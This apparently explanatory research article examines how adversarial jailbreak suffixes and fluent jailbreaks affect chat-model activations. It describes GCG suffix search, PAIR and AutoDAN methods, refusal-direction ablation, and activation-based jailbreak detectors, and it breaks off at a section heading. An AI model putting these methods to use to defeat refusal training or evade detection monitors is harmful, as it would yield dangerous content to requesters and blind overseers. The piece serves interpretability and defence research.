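# Gibberish suffixes and fluent jailbreaks: how unusual are their activations?

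## What are gibberish suffixes, and what would it mean for them to work by noise?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained chat model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, such as one for bomb-making instructions. One kind is the adversarial suffix, a string of text, usually unreadable, that an attacker appends to the request. Models mostly refuse harmful requests made plainly, but adding the right twenty or so tokens of apparent nonsense may get them to comply. Fluent jailbreaks use ordinary language instead, through role play or an appeal to authority.

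We can roughly imagine why a fluent jailbreak works, since people fall for pretexts too, but a gibberish suffix offers no pretext. It may work by acting as noise, disturbing the model's internal state so badly that refusal breaks down along with much of its other behavior. We need to define some terms to make this idea precise enough to test.

### Inside the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For each token it holds a vector of (typically) a few thousand numbers, the token's activation, and a stack of layers changes that vector step by step. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. It begins as a fixed vector for that token, and each layer then makes two additions:

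$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention term brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP term, a small network, processes each token separately. Layers add to the vector rather than replace it, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. In a chat model, that final token belongs to a fixed template that follows the user's text, so a suffix can influence the first word of the reply only if attention carries information from the suffix to the template.

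Much interpretability research assumes that a model represents things such as languages, topics and harmfulness as directions in this space, called features. An activation is then a weighted sum of the features present. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap a little. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it register faintly as well.

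In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the trade-off in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features can overlap because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) also found pairs of features with unrelated meanings that interfere in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small.

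The most important direction here is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found by running chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activations of each group at every layer and every template position after the instruction, subtracted one average from the other, and kept the vector that worked best on a separate validation set. When they erased this direction from all activations, the models largely stopped refusing a benchmark of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous. The result held in 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect and allow that it may actually represent "harm" or "danger". Researchers still extract refusal directions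 by the same subtraction, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### How GCG finds a suffix

Most of the suffixes that researchers have studied come from a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to", followed by the content of the request. The search targets only this opening, but a model that has begun that way tends to go on and give the harmful answer. The opening restates the request because a suffix that only had to make "Sure" likely could succeed by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke instead.

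The quantity to minimise is the negative log-probability of the target opening $x^\star$ given the prompt $x_{1:n}$, which contains the suffix:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star \mid x_{1:n})$$

Text is made of discrete tokens, so the search cannot adjust a suffix in small continuous steps. GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position in the suffix, which gives a rough estimate of how much any swap would help. It shortlists the most promising replacements for each position (256 in the original experiments), draws 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss. Zou and colleagues repeated this 500 times on suffixes of 20 tokens. They summed the loss over 25 requests to find a suffix that works on many requests, and also over several models when they wanted it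 to transfer to other models.

This procedure rewards neither readable text nor large or strange activations. If successful suffixes do have such activations, most of the problem is deciding whether the activations are a by-product of the search or the means by which it lowered the loss.

The suffixes found by the search contain word fragments run together, stray brackets, scraps of markup and oddly placed punctuation. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) calls them "unintelligible", which is true of most but not all. Zou and colleagues noticed that one suffix contained a legible, polite request to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in front. That request is close to the search objective put into words, although the search started from an arbitrary string and had no instruction to write English. Calling a suffix "gibberish" therefore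 describes how it looks to a human reader and doesn't settle how much of it the model processes as an instruction.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak obtains compliance) of 56% when they optimised a suffix for each request separately. A single suffix optimised over 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new ones. When they tried several suffixes in turn, all optimised on smaller open models, they succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. These 2023 models have long since been replaced, and even for models of that period the success rates depend heavily on the set-up. For per-request GCG on the same Llama-2 model, Arditi and colleagues list 34.5% under HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark, while Chao, Robey and colleagues measured 2% in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large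 Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The 2% was measured with Llama Guard, a classifier that had few false positives but missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators recognised, which probably explains some of the gap. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found GCG ineffective on both models it examined.

Suffixes from the same search on the same model also vary widely in how well they work. Ben-Tov and colleagues generated 1,200 of them on Gemma2-2B-it, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. This range is hard to explain only by what the suffixes have in common, such as any disruption that unreadable text causes in the model.

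### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

The oldest fluent jailbreaks are handwritten. In the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) family, a user asks the model to play a character with no restrictions, then makes the harmful request to that character. People found these prompts by trial and error and shared them online. Most of the fluent prompts that researchers compare with GCG come from two automatic methods from 2023.

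PAIR, the method of Chao and colleagues, uses a second language model to attack the target model. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score, and tries again. PAIR needs no access to the target's weights or gradients. The attacker's instructions steer it towards logical appeals, endorsements by an authority, or role play. Chao and colleagues ran up to 30 of these conversations in parallel, each with at most three rounds. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with about 10 queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% with about 256,000 queries. Neither did well on Llama-2, where PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests and GCG on 2%.

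*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a genetic search over readable text. The search starts from a handwritten DAN-type prompt and uses a language model to reword it into a varied population. In each round, it scores the candidates, keeps the best unchanged, swaps sentences between other high scorers, and replaces words with near-synonyms that have appeared in better prompts. It ends when the target model's reply contains no phrase from a list of standard refusals, or when the rounds run out.

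AutoDAN uses the same score as GCG, the log-probability of an affirmative opening. Both methods push a model towards the same first words, but GCG can choose any tokens while AutoDAN has to produce readable prose, so a difference between their activations cannot come from the objective. It could still come from length or starting point, since AutoDAN's prompts run to paragraphs and take their plot from a human author. The first difference practitioners noticed was that a filter for improbable text catches GCG's suffixes but lets AutoDAN's prompts through.

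### The noise-flooding hypothesis

A model that stores features in superposition can tolerate interference between them because ordinary text activates few features at once, and the faint spurious signals can be filtered out. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), the model learns negative offsets during training that hold small spurious activations below a threshold, but these work only while the total interference stays bounded. The protection may also have gaps because, as Wilkinson and Anley point out in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, training corrects only the interference that causes errors on training data. It does not correct interference from feature combinations absent from that data. Their experiments used only a toy classifier of handwritten digits, but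 a gibberish suffix after a request for bomb-making instructions could plausibly produce such a combination.

From here the noise-flooding hypothesis is a short step. It is the idea that suffixes work by adding large, undirected disturbance to many overlapping features, among them those that trigger refusal. The interference exceeds what the model can filter, the refusal signal drowns, and the model carries on with the request. This bundles together three claims that need separate evidence:

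1. Size: suffixes produce unusually large activations, as measured by the length of the vectors.
2. Strangeness: those activations are off-distribution, meaning that they lie away from the activations that ordinary text produces.
3. Cause: the size or strangeness is itself what makes the model comply.

Size and strangeness are different properties, since a vector of normal length can point where no ordinary text points. More importantly, an activation can be both large and strange without either property causing the model to comply. Suppose an activation has length 100 and a component of 10 along the refusal direction. A suffix adds a vector of length 200 at right angles to everything already there, and also subtracts 10 along the refusal direction. The new activation has a length of about 223, more than double the original, and is far from anything ordinary. Yet if the refusal component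 determines whether the model refuses, the model complies because of the small subtraction. Without that subtraction, the activation would be just as strange, with a length of about 224, and the model would refuse.

Real models rescale each activation before a layer uses it, so the addition of 200 in the example would by itself cut the refusal component from 10% of the total length to about 4.5%. A large addition could therefore weaken refusal just by diluting this component, and only experiments can settle whether it does. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tests a related question in models that take images as well as text. It estimates the direction in which successful jailbreaks shift the models' activations. Pushing activations along that direction turned 67.7 to 80.1% of refused harmful requests into jailbreaks, while a random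 push of the same length did so for at most 1.6%. The experiment did not test suffixes, but it shows that a large displacement may have little effect if it points in the wrong direction.

Noise alone also doesn't explain why refusal would weaken, since a random push along the refusal direction should strengthen the signal about as often as it weakens it. The hypothesis needs a further assumption, perhaps that refusal depends on a delicate pattern that noise breaks more easily than it creates. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) proposes roughly this kind of account, in which the activations of recognised harmful requests occupy a closed region and a jailbreak works by shifting them out of it. A big enough random shift in almost any direction would do that, so the account closely resembles noise flooding. However, it concerns jailbreaks in general, and the paper also found that in the deeper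 layers jailbreak activations cluster together and partly overlap the region they are supposed to have left.

In two rival explanations, suffixes look like noise but do not act like it. In one, the suffix exploits interference in a precisely chosen pattern, so that many small overlaps add up on the features that matter. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) demonstrates this effect in toy models and image classifiers. In the other, the suffix drives a specific mechanism, such as suppressing the refusal direction or diverting attention away from the harmful request.

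The two rival explanations are compatible with each other, since a suffix might suppress the refusal direction through well-aimed interference. Neither fits well with noise flooding. Superposition alone is not evidence for noise. As superposition formed in their toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack, but they had calculated those attacks to do the most damage for their size. They were hesitant to say how far the finding extends to real networks. If noise flooding is right, such calculation should hardly matter, and a random disturbance as large as a suffix's should work nearly as well.

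## How much noise would it take to disturb many features at once?

The size of the random disturbance needed to stop refusals depends mostly on geometry, so we can estimate it roughly with simple arithmetic before running any experiment.

### What a random vector does to one feature

Take an activation with $d$ dimensions and add a vector of length $r$ that points in a random direction. The noise disturbs a feature by the length of its projection, the part of the noise that lies along the feature's direction. By Pythagoras, the squared projections onto $d$ perpendicular directions add up to $r^2$. A random vector favours none of these directions, so each squared projection averages $r^2/d$. The projection onto any one feature direction of unit length therefore averages zero, with a standard deviation of

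$$\sigma = \frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama 3 8B, noise of length 20 typically shifts a given feature by 20/64, or about 0.31, while a vector of the same length pointing along that feature shifts it by 20.

A model in superposition has many more features than dimensions, so one of them might be unlucky. For $m$ feature directions, the largest projection is at most about

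$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{d}}\sqrt{2\ln m}.$$

With 100,000 features this comes to about 1.5. The projections follow a bell curve, whose tail falls so steeply that even the largest of 100,000 draws rarely reaches five standard deviations. Overlap between features doesn't raise the figure, because overlapping features move together, which leaves fewer independent chances of an extreme value.

Noise flooding is right that random noise disturbs every feature at once, but whether the disturbance matters depends on how much of it the model can filter out. If, for illustration, the model filters out any spurious activation below 1, noise of length 20 pushes about 70 of the 100,000 features over that threshold. Noise of length 40 pushes about 5,500 over it, nearly eighty times as many. Flooding could therefore start quite suddenly as noise grows, and a test that used too little noise would miss it.

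The refusal component is harder to disturb with random noise. In the earlier example, the activation had a length of 100 and a component of 10 along the refusal direction. In 4,096 dimensions, random noise of length 200 typically changes that component by about 3, up or down. It would cancel the component completely less than once in a thousand draws. For the typical change to equal 10, the noise would need a length of 640, more than six times the activation's length.

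### Between noise and aim

The same square root appears in older research on image classifiers. For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to the worst-case perturbation by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers and to cases between pure noise and perfect aim. They drew a random subspace of $k$ dimensions and looked for the shortest perturbation inside it that changes the classifier's answer. Its length is about

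$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

times that of the best perturbation in the whole space. A single random direction, $k=1$, gives the factor of $\sqrt{d}$, or 64 in 4,096 dimensions. That figure is generous to noise, since the calculation allows the attacker to reverse the random direction if it points the wrong way. A search over a random 1% of the dimensions lowers the factor to 10.

This middle case may be the closest to a GCG suffix. The search can only choose among tokens, so it probably can't produce the ideal displacement. It may instead find a long one, with only a small part in the useful direction. Such a displacement would look mostly random, even though the search selected it for that small part.

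Blind selection alone would not achieve much. The original GCG tried about 256,000 candidates. The best of 256,000 random vectors of length 20 would have a projection of about 1.6 along a chosen direction, only 8% of the projection of a perfectly aligned vector. GCG does better because it follows a gradient and builds on each improvement. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) similarly reports that detecting adversarial weaknesses with random perturbations may require computation that grows exponentially with the dimension. Its classifiers tolerated large random perturbations but failed under small adversarial ones.

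This assumes that the boundary between refusing and complying is fairly flat. Fawzi and colleagues assume that it curves only gently near the data, and their estimates matched the deep image classifiers they tested. If the boundary curves sharply, much less noise can be enough to cross it. Suppose a model refuses only when the activation lies inside a ball of radius 50, and a harmful request puts it 49 from the centre, 1 unit inside the surface. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the line from the centre, so noise of length $t$ moves the activation to about $\sqrt{49^2+t^2}$ from the centre, which exceeds 50 once $t$ reaches about 10. If the boundary were flat and equally close, the noise would typically need a length of 64, and half the time it would move the activation away from the boundary.

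Noise flooding can therefore work only if refusal occupies a small, closed region, much like the one that *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* proposes. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls refusal, which fits a flatter boundary better but doesn't rule out curvature in other directions. A small region would also make refusal fragile, so ordinary variation in how people phrase harmful requests should often get past it.

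### Why size alone does little

The layer equations given earlier leave out the rescaling. In most current models, each attention or feed-forward block (the MLP) receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) writes this out for the residual stream $h_l$ at layer $l$, in a form equivalent to

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \quad m_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l)), \quad h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l.$$

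The usual normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and then multiplies by constants:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\,h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Here $g$ holds one learned scaling factor per coordinate. If $h$ becomes ten times as long but keeps its direction, the factor of ten cancels and the block receives the same input. An activation that is unusual only in its size therefore gives the next block an ordinary input.

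Adding noise changes the vector's direction as well as its length. In thousands of dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the original activation, which we call the signal. If the noise is three times as long as the signal, their sum is about $\sqrt{1+3^2}=\sqrt{10}$ times as long as the signal. After normalisation, the signal keeps $1/\sqrt{10}$ of its former strength, or about 0.32. With noise ten times as long, it keeps about 0.10.

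Some version of noise flooding could work through this dilution, but dilution weakens every feature in the signal by the same factor. If refusal falls to a third of its strength, so do the features that represent the request, its topic and its language. For the model to give a useful harmful answer, the dilution would have to be strong enough to stop refusal but weak enough that the model still understands the request. That is possible if refusal depends on a threshold while the content of the answer depends on the relative strengths of the features, but this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the geometry.

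Normalisation also limits how strongly noise can activate the wrong feature. However long the noise is, its typical component along any one feature of the 4,096-dimensional model is 1/64 of the total length, or 1.6%, and the largest among 100,000 features is about 7.5%. The refusal component in the earlier example was 10% of the activation's length before any noise was added, so undirected noise can hide strong features more easily than it can imitate them.

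The noise would also have to travel from the suffix to the template tokens where the reply begins, and only attention can carry it there. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the normalised activations at earlier positions. A suffix token whose activation is ten times as long as usual therefore sends the same information as one of ordinary length pointing the same way. The extra length doesn't increase its attention weight either, since the model computes the weights from normalised vectors too. But a vector that grows in only a few coordinates also changes direction, and attention does carry that change to other positions.

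Averaging also weakens undirected noise. If attention gives equal weight to twenty suffix tokens carrying independent random vectors of the same length, their average has only about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, times that length, whereas it would keep the full length if the vectors all pointed the same way.

The size of the stream can still matter at its own token position, because the model adds each block's output to the stream without normalising the stream itself. A perpendicular update of length 5 turns a stream of length 50 by about 5.7 degrees, but a stream of length 150 by only 1.9 degrees. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a block cannot correct for this because normalisation removes information about each token's size. The block can match the usual size across tokens, but it will have too little effect on a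 token whose stream is unusually long. If later layers write the refusal signal at the template tokens, an inflated stream at those tokens could weaken it, but large activations on the suffix alone would not be enough.

Streams also lengthen with depth on any text. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest reason. If each of $L$ layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the total length is about $\sqrt{L}$. After 64 layers, the stream is about eight units long, and a new layer needs an output of similar length to overwrite it. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that the layers' contributions relative to the stream drop sharply near the middle and stay small until the last few layers. A long activation in a late layer may therefore just reflect the layer's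 depth.

### What superposition adds

So far, each feature has received only its own share of the noise, without interference from other features. If $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly the feature is active, a readout along that direction gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The interference with feature $j$ is the sum of the other features' activations, each multiplied by its overlap with $j$. Suppose 1,000 other features become active at a strength of 0.5, and each overlaps $j$ by 1/64, the typical overlap of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. If all the terms have the same sign, they add up to 7.8. If the signs are random, they mostly cancel, leaving about 0.25. The total disturbance has a length of roughly 16 in both cases, and random noise of that length would also typically disturb $j$ by about $16/\sqrt{4096} = 0.25$.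 In this example, superposition doesn't make the model more sensitive to undirected noise, but it does let an attacker disturb $j$ much more by activating many features whose small overlaps add up.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, makes the same distinction when it describes how an adversary can coordinate activations to overwhelm a model's filtering. It also notes that compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees recovery only under random conditions, not adversarial ones. If anything, the theory behind superposition suggests that models should tolerate some random interference.

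The toy experiments on superposition use attacks that exploit the coordinated case. Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations one-tenth as long as the average input. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, but this worked poorly on the sparsest networks, whose output units were at zero 99% of the time and gave almost no gradient. They then calculated the best attack on each feature from the network's weights and used the most damaging one. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training on such attacks reduced superposition, but the attacks had to be 80% as long as the input to remove it entirely.

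Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks and varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. With the calculated attacks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability correlated almost perfectly with features per dimension (r ≈ 0.99). Most of their results used a one-step gradient attack instead. Vulnerability to this attack also rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features paired off in opposite directions. Networks trained on attacked examples had less superposition. In the networks they compared, average interference was half as high with this training as without it.

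They also tested ResNet18, an image classifier, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split an activation into a short list of active features. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and images altered by a strong iterative attack activated 351. This increase looks a lot like flooding, but coordinated interference would also activate extra features, because the attack works through them, and a weaker one-step attack raised the count only to 128. The comparison did not include a random perturbation of equal length, which could have shown whether the extra features came from disturbance in general or from the attack's specific direction.

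The most direct evidence on aim comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the published version of the 2025 paper *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to say which of several groups of inputs had the largest total, while forcing the information through a layer with fewer dimensions than groups. In this setting, the best attack is a formula. To turn answer $a$ into answer $b$, the input should change in proportion to

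$$\delta \propto W^\top (w_b - w_a),$$

where $W$ maps inputs into the narrow layer and $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the directions from which the network reads the two answers. The formula gives each input a small push, with a sign and size set by how its direction overlaps the difference between the two answers.

They then ran a standard gradient attack without giving it the formula. The perturbations it found matched the formula with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Random directions scored 0.00. Two searches that did not use the model's gradients still scored 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest network, so a fairly crude search can find much of the pattern. The perturbations would look arbitrary to someone who didn't know the geometry.

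Other tests in the same paper changed the geometry. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were answers, the network gave each answer its own perpendicular direction, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When the researchers forced one answer's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other answers left its inputs unchanged. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks only to the extent that their geometries matched. The transfer rate was 5% when the training data did not constrain the arrangement of directions, 33% when it partly fixed the arrangement, and 98% when it fixed nearly all of it.

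### How far these results carry

Stevinson and colleagues also tested trained image classifiers, mostly vision transformers, with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how well overlaps between the output directions predicted an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Strong weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, produced a similar effect without a built-in narrow layer because it made the network use fewer of its dimensions.

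The same classifiers allow a rough comparison of aimed and unaimed disturbance. With the widest layer, accuracy was 89.1% on clean images, 77.2% on images with common corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects, and 13.8% under a small optimised attack. A separate test on a larger vision model used only images on which an attack had succeeded. With random noise in place of the attack, the model's accuracy on those images was 98%. Because of this selection, the contrast overstates how often attacks work, but the high accuracy under noise is informative if the noise was about as large as the attack.

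In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) question how much these studies establish about superposition itself. The attack formula holds for any network that maps its inputs linearly and reads its answers linearly, whether or not its features overlap, so a match with the formula does not show that superposition caused the weakness. The experiment in which all attacks failed widened the layer relative to the number of answers, so it did not show what would happen if a network of fixed width could hold the same features without overlap. In the trained classifiers, the researchers measured overlap only at the output, where the features are the class labels, and not among the features inside the network.

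The survey is also cautious about Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, which does not measure superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis inferred that robust classifiers have less superposition because sparse autoencoders reconstruct their activations more accurately, but the survey notes that other explanations have not been tested. Bereska and colleagues (2025) used a different estimate of how many features a network uses and found that the number can rise as a network becomes more robust. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has shown how common or necessary this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

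These criticisms mostly concern whether superposition makes networks vulnerable. They don't support the noise-flooding explanation, which requires undirected disturbance to be effective. In all of the toy experiments, the increase in vulnerability came from perturbations selected by search or calculation to do damage. The results therefore support coordinated interference more than noise, but they may not extend to language models. None of the attacks targeted a language model or had to work through discrete tokens and many layers of attention, as a suffix does.

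### Predictions that separate noise from aim

Some of the most striking facts about suffixes cannot decide between the two explanations. An attack that coordinates many unrelated features would probably look like nonsense. It would also produce strange activations, since natural text doesn't combine features in that way, and it might activate more features than usual. More useful tests look for effects that depend on direction:

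1. If undirected noise is enough, random vectors as long as a suffix's displacement, added at the same layer and positions, should stop refusals about as often as the suffix does. If aim matters, they should do little until they are many times longer.
2. Shuffling a suffix's tokens leaves it unreadable and probably keeps its activations about as large. A suffix that works as noise should survive this, but one that depends on a precise pattern should lose most of its effect.
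3. Noise from many independently found suffixes should point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel when averaged. Suffixes that suppress refusal should leave a common component in the average, most likely along the refusal direction.
4. Among suffixes from the same search, those that displace activations furthest should succeed most often if noise is the cause. If direction is the cause, a suffix's effect along one or a few directions should predict success better than its total size does.
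5. Noise strong enough to break refusal should also damage the model's grasp of the request and the quality of its answer. A well-aimed suffix can leave both largely intact.
6. Undirected noise doesn't depend on the details of a model's geometry, so a suffix that works as noise should transfer widely. A suffix that exploits particular overlaps should transfer mainly to models that arrange their features in a similar way.
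7. If researchers restore the refusal component that a suffix has removed, and leave the rest of its displacement in place, a model overwhelmed by noise should still comply. A model that complied because of the missing component should refuse again.

The last test is the most informative if a suffix's displacement mixes an aimed part with a random by-product of the constrained search, as the intermediate case of Fawzi and colleagues suggests it could. The random part might make up most of the displacement, and the suffix would then look like noise in several of the other tests. Restoring the refusal component removes the aimed part, so it shows whether the random part has any effect by itself.

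## How is an unusual activation measured, and what is a fair comparison?

Several of these predictions depend on how far a suffix displaces activations, or how unusual the displaced activations are. Researchers measure both in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same activation. The results also depend on which token and layer they choose, and on what they compare the suffix with.

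### Length and distance

The simplest measure is the activation norm, the Euclidean length of the vector $h$:

$$\lVert h\rVert=\sqrt{h_1^2+\dots+h_d^2}.$$

Comparing norms directly tests whether activations are unusual in size, but it ignores their direction. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found broadly similar average magnitudes for benign and jailbreak prompts, especially in Llama and Mistral models, but the averages hid consistent local differences.

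To measure strangeness, we need a reference set of ordinary activations. If $\mu$ is their mean, $\lVert h-\mu\rVert$ is the distance of an activation from the centre. This treats all directions alike, although ordinary activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the usual spread:

$$D_M(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}.$$

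Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the reference set, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula divides each deviation by that coordinate's standard deviation and takes the length of the resulting vector. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses this distance to detect jailbreaks because its features have unequal variances and correlate strongly across layers.

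Suppose activations have only two coordinates, uncorrelated and centred on zero, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. The point (15, 0) has norm 15 but lies only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1.5. The point (0, 3) has norm 3 but a Mahalanobis distance of 6. By Mahalanobis distance, the second point is four times as unusual for this reference set, even though its norm is one fifth as large.

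The norm can also stay almost the same when nearly every coordinate changes. Some models have massive activations, which are single coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Suppose one coordinate is always near 1000 and the other 4,095 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The norm is about 1,002. Doubling the other coordinates raises it to about 1,008, an increase of 0.6%. If only the large coordinate grows, by 10%, the norm grows by almost 10%. The doubling would be easy to detect with the Mahalanobis distance, because the contribution of the 4,095 coordinates rises from about 64 to 128.

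A typical activation in 4,096 dimensions has a Mahalanobis distance of about $\sqrt{4096}=64$, because ordinary variation in each coordinate adds about 1 to the squared distance. A distance of 6 is extreme in two dimensions but would be unusually close to the centre in 4,096. A distance therefore means little unless we also know the distances of ordinary activations.

Estimating $\Sigma$ is difficult too. In 4,096 dimensions it has more than 8 million distinct entries, and with fewer reference activations than dimensions, the estimate has no inverse. With twice as many activations as dimensions, the estimate can be inverted but fits the reference set too closely. If activations are normally distributed, new ordinary ones then come out about 40% further from the mean than those used to fit the matrix. Suffixes would therefore look unusual next to the reference set even if they were ordinary,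 so the comparison needs ordinary prompts that were not used in the fit.

*TrajGuard* (2026), a method that monitors activations while the model replies, makes the estimate more stable by keeping only the main directions of variation and regularising the covariance. But keeping only those directions removes any displacement outside them from the measurement, and a nonsense string could plausibly cause such a displacement.

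### Neighbours and dimension

The Mahalanobis distance describes the reference set as a single ellipsoidal cloud. Suppose instead that ordinary activations form two tight clusters along some direction, with prose at −10 and computer code at +10. An activation at 0 is exactly at the mean, so its distance is zero, even though no ordinary activation is anywhere near it. The nearest-neighbour distance catches this case:

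$$D_k(h)=\lVert h-x_{(k)}\rVert,$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest reference activation. This distance shrinks as the reference set grows, however, and coordinates with a large spread dominate it, as they do the norm.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) replaces the distance with the rank of the nearest neighbour. At each layer, it subtracts a prompt's rank distance to malicious prompts from its rank distance to benign ones. Ranks are less sensitive to scale, but their difference shows only which group is closer, not whether the activations are far from both, as noise flooding predicts they may be.

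Local intrinsic dimension describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows as we look further from a point. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a reference point lies within distance $r$, the definition is

$$\mathrm{LID}=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

On a flat surface, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, so the local intrinsic dimension is 2. For points spread evenly through $m$ dimensions, it is $m$. A simple estimate is $\bar r/(r_k-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours and $r_k$ is the distance to the furthest of them. If the average is 90% of the furthest distance, the estimate is 9. In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) multiply this estimate by $k$, which doesn't affect comparisons as long as $k$ stays the same. They expect adversarial prompts to score higher because these prompts reach more complex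 and less well-defined regions.

An activation can also score high simply because it is far from the whole reference set, which makes its neighbours all about equally far away. If their distances run from 99 to 101 with an average of 100, the estimate is 100, regardless of the structure of the nearby space.

Yung and colleagues also don't measure the attacked model's activations. Their vectors come from a separate network trained to recognise which benign dataset a prompt belongs to. They found estimates for single tokens inadequate because a token's neighbours are often stop words such as "the". *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the model's own activations and treats all the tokens of a prompt as one cloud of points. Its estimates are reliable only for prompts of around 500 tokens, while a typical suffix has 20. The estimates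 also rise when a text's meaning is disrupted, so a high value might not distinguish a working suffix from other nonsense.

### Where to measure, and against what

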